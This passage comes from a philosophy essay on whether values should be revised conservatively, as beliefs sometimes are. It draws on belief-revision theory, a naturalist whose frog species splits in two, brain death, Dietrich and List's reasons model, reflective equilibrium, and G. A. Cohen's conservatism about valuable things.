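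Beliefs, unlike values, can be true or false, which makes conservatism harder to defend for beliefs. Deciding that a coin landed tails does nothing to make it so. Preferences do not seem to have this problem. If you cannot choose between two equally good flats, you can pick one, start looking forward to living there, and lose interest in the other. Nobody would accuse you of the kind of mistake you would make by deciding how the coin landed.

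But truth also makes conservatism less dangerous for beliefs, because someone who is wrong about the coin can check it. *Conservatism, Basic Beliefs, and the Diachronic and Social Nature of Epistemic Justification* defends conservatism about basic beliefs on roughly these grounds, arguing that our practice of justifying beliefs is social, extends over time and corrects itself. It is much less obvious that our practice of holding values corrects itself.

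The naturalist cannot rely on differential conservatism either. By that norm, she should keep her present value when the alternatives are equally good, but none of her four repairs is her present value.

### What the conservative rule can learn

How far experience corrects a conservative agent is partly a mathematical question. The mechanic described earlier, who revised the plausibility ordering as little as possible, could succeed if able to observe working parts as well as broken ones. Baccini and colleagues add that success depends on how the agent initially ranks the possibilities and on correct observations.

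Suppose the mechanic wants to know whether a car's headlights work and whether its horn works, which makes four possibilities. In this case, the conservative rule is guaranteed to succeed only if the mechanic starts by treating all four as equally plausible, with no prior opinion about which is true.

Even that ordering does not protect the mechanic from mistaken reports. Suppose the headlights work, the horn is broken, and a careless assistant reports as follows:

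1. "The horn works." The mechanic moves the two possibilities with a working horn to the front.
2. "The headlights are broken." The mechanic now thinks that the horn works and the headlights do not.
3. "The headlights work." The mechanic now thinks that both work.
4. "The horn is broken." The two possibilities with a broken horn have been tied at the back all along, so they move to the front together.

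The mechanic now has no view about the headlights, and will never form one if the assistant goes on reporting only that the horn is broken, even though the assistant has corrected both mistakes. A less conservative rule, *lexicographic revision*, moves every possibility that fits a report ahead of every possibility that doesn't. A mechanic who used it would get the right answer after the fourth report.

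Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, explains that this failure occurs because the conservative rule accepts new information only under the conditions that the agent currently believes to hold. The mechanic accepted that the headlights worked, but only on the assumption that the horn did, and so lost the belief along with the assumption.

Sometimes this is the right way to learn. In Liberatore's example, Bruno's cat escapes at a railway station, and Bruno thinks it has run outside. While searching the streets, he hears meowing under a pickup truck. Then someone phones to say the cat is in a room at the station. Bruno should still believe that he heard meowing, but the conservative rule makes him forget it. In a second version, he instead sees something move under the truck and takes it to be a cat because he thinks his own cat is out there. After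 the phone call, he should no longer be sure that it was a cat, and the conservative rule gives this result. Both stories have the same form (believe *x*, believe *y*, believe not-*x*), so no rule that depends only on the form can give the right result in both.

The same distinction matters for what people want. While the naturalist believed that there was one species, she came to want to keep visitors away from the pond at night and to move frogs between the pond and the rest of the valley so that they would interbreed. She should probably keep the first wish, but she should give up the second, which made sense only if the frogs were one species. A rule of giving up everything she had come to want under the old assumption would be too drastic, while a rule of giving up nothing would leave her trying to cross two species.

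Liberatore also finds that minimal change does not determine how to extend the conservative rule to conditional news, such as "if the cat is outside, it is under the truck", because several new orderings can be equally minimal changes. To choose between them, Liberatore adds a *principle of naivety*, which is to keep treating a possibility as likely until something contradicts it. This principle would help the naturalist little, because nothing has contradicted any of her repairs.

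### What could count as learning for values?

The naturalist could treat her reactions as evidence. Suppose she imagines hearing that only the pond species has survived, and then that only the common species has. If she wanted both species to survive, each piece of news should feel as bad as losing everything. If she wanted frogs of either sort, neither should feel like a loss. If each species counts for half, each piece of news should feel like half a loss, and if she cares only about the pond species, only the second should upset her. Her two reactions would therefore be enough to distinguish the four repairs. Baccini and colleagues prove that a conservative agent can solve this kind of problem.

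But their results assume that there is a fact for the agent to find. Neither the state of the car's horn nor the reports depend on what the mechanic thinks. The naturalist's reactions, however, may depend on the repair she has already chosen. If she decides to care about the pond species, she will spend her mornings at the pond and grow fond of it, and the thought of losing it will upset her more. If she decides instead to care about frogs of either sort, she might walk all over the valley and be equally content. Each choice would then produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

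Her first reactions, before she has chosen anything, are better evidence. If they are strong and clear, she may be discovering something that was already true of her. In that case she should go by them and does not need to measure how far each repair is from her old value. If they are weak or change with her mood, there may be no such fact to discover.

A friend could correct her too, by pointing out that she has never worried about common animals disappearing from the valley, or by describing a case she had not thought of. On some views of ethics, there are truths about what is worth caring about, and such criticism is evidence about them. Conservatism about values would then be about as defensible as conservatism about beliefs. If there are no such truths, a disagreement between the naturalist and her friend might show only that they care about different things.

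Conservatives about belief face a related worry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger White argues that someone who trusts her present beliefs simply because they are hers should also avoid rethinking them, since she would see any change of mind as a move into error. Abelard Podgorski proposes a milder conservatism, on which people need not reopen a question until they have a reason to. This view suits values well. The naturalist did nothing wrong by going twenty years without asking exactly what she valued about the frog. But the geneticists have now given her a reason to ask, and Podgorski's view does not cover how she should answer.

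### The objection from arbitrariness

If nothing corrects values in the way that experience corrects beliefs, it matters more where they start. This is the basis of an objection to minimal change, which we can set out as follows:

1. Which change is smallest depends on accidental features of the agent's old values.
2. Accidental features of her old values give her no reason to choose one new value over another.
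3. If a rule's result depends on features that give her no reason to choose it, the result has no authority over her.
4. Therefore, the smallest change has no authority over her.

Premise 1 is true of the naturalist, whose smallest change depends on how she happened to word her goal, and of the diner whose tie disappeared when one restaurant turned out to be two, but it is not true in every case. Reversing all three of the diner's preferences is a larger change than reversing two of them, whatever she calls the restaurants, and a machine that values only the temperature of a gas can often keep its utilities when its theory of physics changes. The objection applies only where reasonable descriptions of the old values lead to different results.

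Premise 2 is too strong if "accidental" means having an accidental origin. Most people came to love their friends because of where they happened to live or work, and this gives them no reason to swap those friends for others. The worry about accidental origins is more serious for beliefs. If two people have equally coherent but conflicting beliefs, at most one of them can be right, and it seems biased for each to favour their own. People do not have to be impartial in this way between their own friends and other people's.

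The premise is more plausible for features that the agent never cared about. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) makes a similar point about standards of good reasoning. Many people care whether their thinking leads to truth or happiness, but only someone with "a deep and free-floating conservatism" would care whether it meets standards that merely happen to be part of our language. The naturalist may love frogs because she grew up beside a pond, and that love can still give her reasons, but it would be odd if the phrase she once wrote in her diary did too.

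Premise 3 fails if authority only means that the agent may go along with the result. You do nothing wrong by tossing a coin to choose between two equally good flats. If the naturalist thinks that her four repairs are equally good, she could use the wording of her diary to choose between them in the same way. The premise is much harder to reject if authority means that she ought to choose this result over the others, because a coin toss cannot show that taking the other flat would be a mistake.

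The objection therefore does little to weaken Grüne-Yanoff's principle, which is only a permission, but it counts more strongly against the claim he draws from it, that people should make no unnecessary changes. When the smallest change depends on something the naturalist has no reason to care about, she makes no mistake by choosing a larger one.

### Keeping the letter and losing the point

Sometimes the smallest change looks like the wrong one. Before mechanical ventilators, a patient's heart and brain stopped working within minutes of each other, so a doctor who wanted to keep patients alive could check for a pulse without asking which organ mattered. A ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped, so the doctor's old category of living patients splits in two.

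The smallest change may be for the doctor to keep counting anyone with a pulse as alive, since the test and its verdicts would stay the same. But beds would then go to patients who will never be conscious again, when other patients could recover in them. The doctor presumably wanted to keep people alive so that they could have more of their lives, and a beating heart alone is not enough for that.

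A conservative could reply that this measures the change too narrowly. The doctor also wanted patients to wake up, talk to their families and go home. A pulse used to be necessary for all of these and a good sign that they were still possible. If we include these preferences, valuing a pulse for its own sake is a large change, and the conservative can agree that it is wrong. This seems to me the best reply, but it relies on the doctor having enough other preferences that reflect the purpose of the old one. The naturalist may not have enough of them.

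The conservative could add that people are not always honest about the point of their values. A hospital that is short of beds has a motive to conclude that its commitment to keeping people alive was never meant to cover patients who are expensive to treat. A rule about the pulse is harder to reinterpret. This is a good reason to be slow to depart from the letter of a value, but it depends more on whether we can trust the person interpreting the value than on the size of the change.

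### Revising by reasons

The doctor's case suggests revising preferences by going back to the reasons behind them. In 2013, Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List published a formal model that works this way. Each alternative has certain properties, and only some properties motivate the agent at any given time. Her *weighing relation* ranks sets of properties, and she prefers the alternative whose set of motivating properties ranks higher. Her preferences change when different properties begin to motivate her.

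The naturalist could use the model to extend her values instead of looking for the smallest change. Suppose she can think of three properties that might have motivated her:

| | Both survive | Only the pond species survives | Only the common species survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted frogs sing in the valley | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The valley keeps all its species | Yes | No | No | No |
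| No species dies out everywhere | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If she cares only about the singing, she should want spotted frogs of either sort. If she cares only about the valley's species, she should want both to survive. If she cares only about avoiding worldwide extinction, she should care about the pond species. Three of her repairs correspond to these three reasons. The model can also produce a new repair. If she cares about both the singing and avoiding worldwide extinction, and thinks outcomes with more of these properties are better, she is indifferent between both species surviving and only the pond species surviving. She ranks the survival of only the common species next and the loss of both last.

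This works because the three properties still make sense after the discovery. A goal such as "protect the valley's wildlife" would be no easier to apply to the new outcomes than her old value was. For the former believer who had gone to church only for God's sake, no alternative would have the property that used to motivate her.

The model is also conservative, since Dietrich and List treat the weighing relation as stable. In the model, someone who always counts mathematics against a university course could stop noticing how much of it a course contains, but could never come to want more of it. People do sometimes change in that way, and they would again need something like a measure of distance to decide how much their weighing should change.

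### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* allows revision at every level. People start with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and adjust whichever seems less secure until they fit together. In the *wide* version that Norman Daniels developed, people also consider background theories, which for the naturalist would include genetics.

Suppose she has given money for years to protect rare orchids and has never minded when a common weed disappeared from the valley. Caring about the pond species would fit this pattern, so she has a reason to choose that repair even if it is not the smallest change. She might also decide she was wrong about the weeds.

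Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, describe reasoning as a balance of this kind, in which people should, other things being equal, both minimise change and make their views as coherent as possible. They tried to find out whether simple counting could settle how much change a given gain in coherence justifies. They conclude that the relation between conservatism and coherence is more complex than a rule such as "never add more new beliefs than new explanations" allows. For example, if Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, you can reasonably infer that Albert believes this and that he wants you to know it, even though you have added two beliefs and only one explanation.

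Reflective equilibrium also needs some conservatism to get started. According to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, the philosopher Ted Poston argues that coherence cannot make a set of beliefs more credible unless they already have some credibility, and that simply holding them provides it. If the naturalist's judgement about orchids deserved no weight, a principle would gain no support from agreeing with it. The weight can be slight, though, and she can withdraw it later. This conservatism is much weaker than the advice to end up as close as possible to where she started, but people who begin with different judgements may still reach different equilibria.

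### Cohen's conservatism about things

The best-known philosophical defence of conservatism about value, G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), is about preserving valuable things rather than revising one's values. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. On his view, someone who could get a slightly better painting by destroying a good one should hesitate, because the first painting would be gone. He also thought it reasonable to cherish things for their place in one's own life, such as an old eraser that he would not have swapped for a new one.

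On this view, if each species is valuable, the naturalist has a reason to protect both and should not think of one as a replacement for the other. But that reason comes from the frogs, not from her old value. Someone who moved to the valley yesterday and had never thought about frogs would have much the same reason to protect them.

One could try to apply Cohen's argument to preferences by treating them as existing things that may be worth keeping. The argument would not protect all of them, since Cohen wanted to preserve only what is valuable, and a craving for cigarettes probably is not. The naturalist's twenty-year devotion to her frogs may well be worth keeping for its own sake, but she could remain devoted to them under any of the four repairs.
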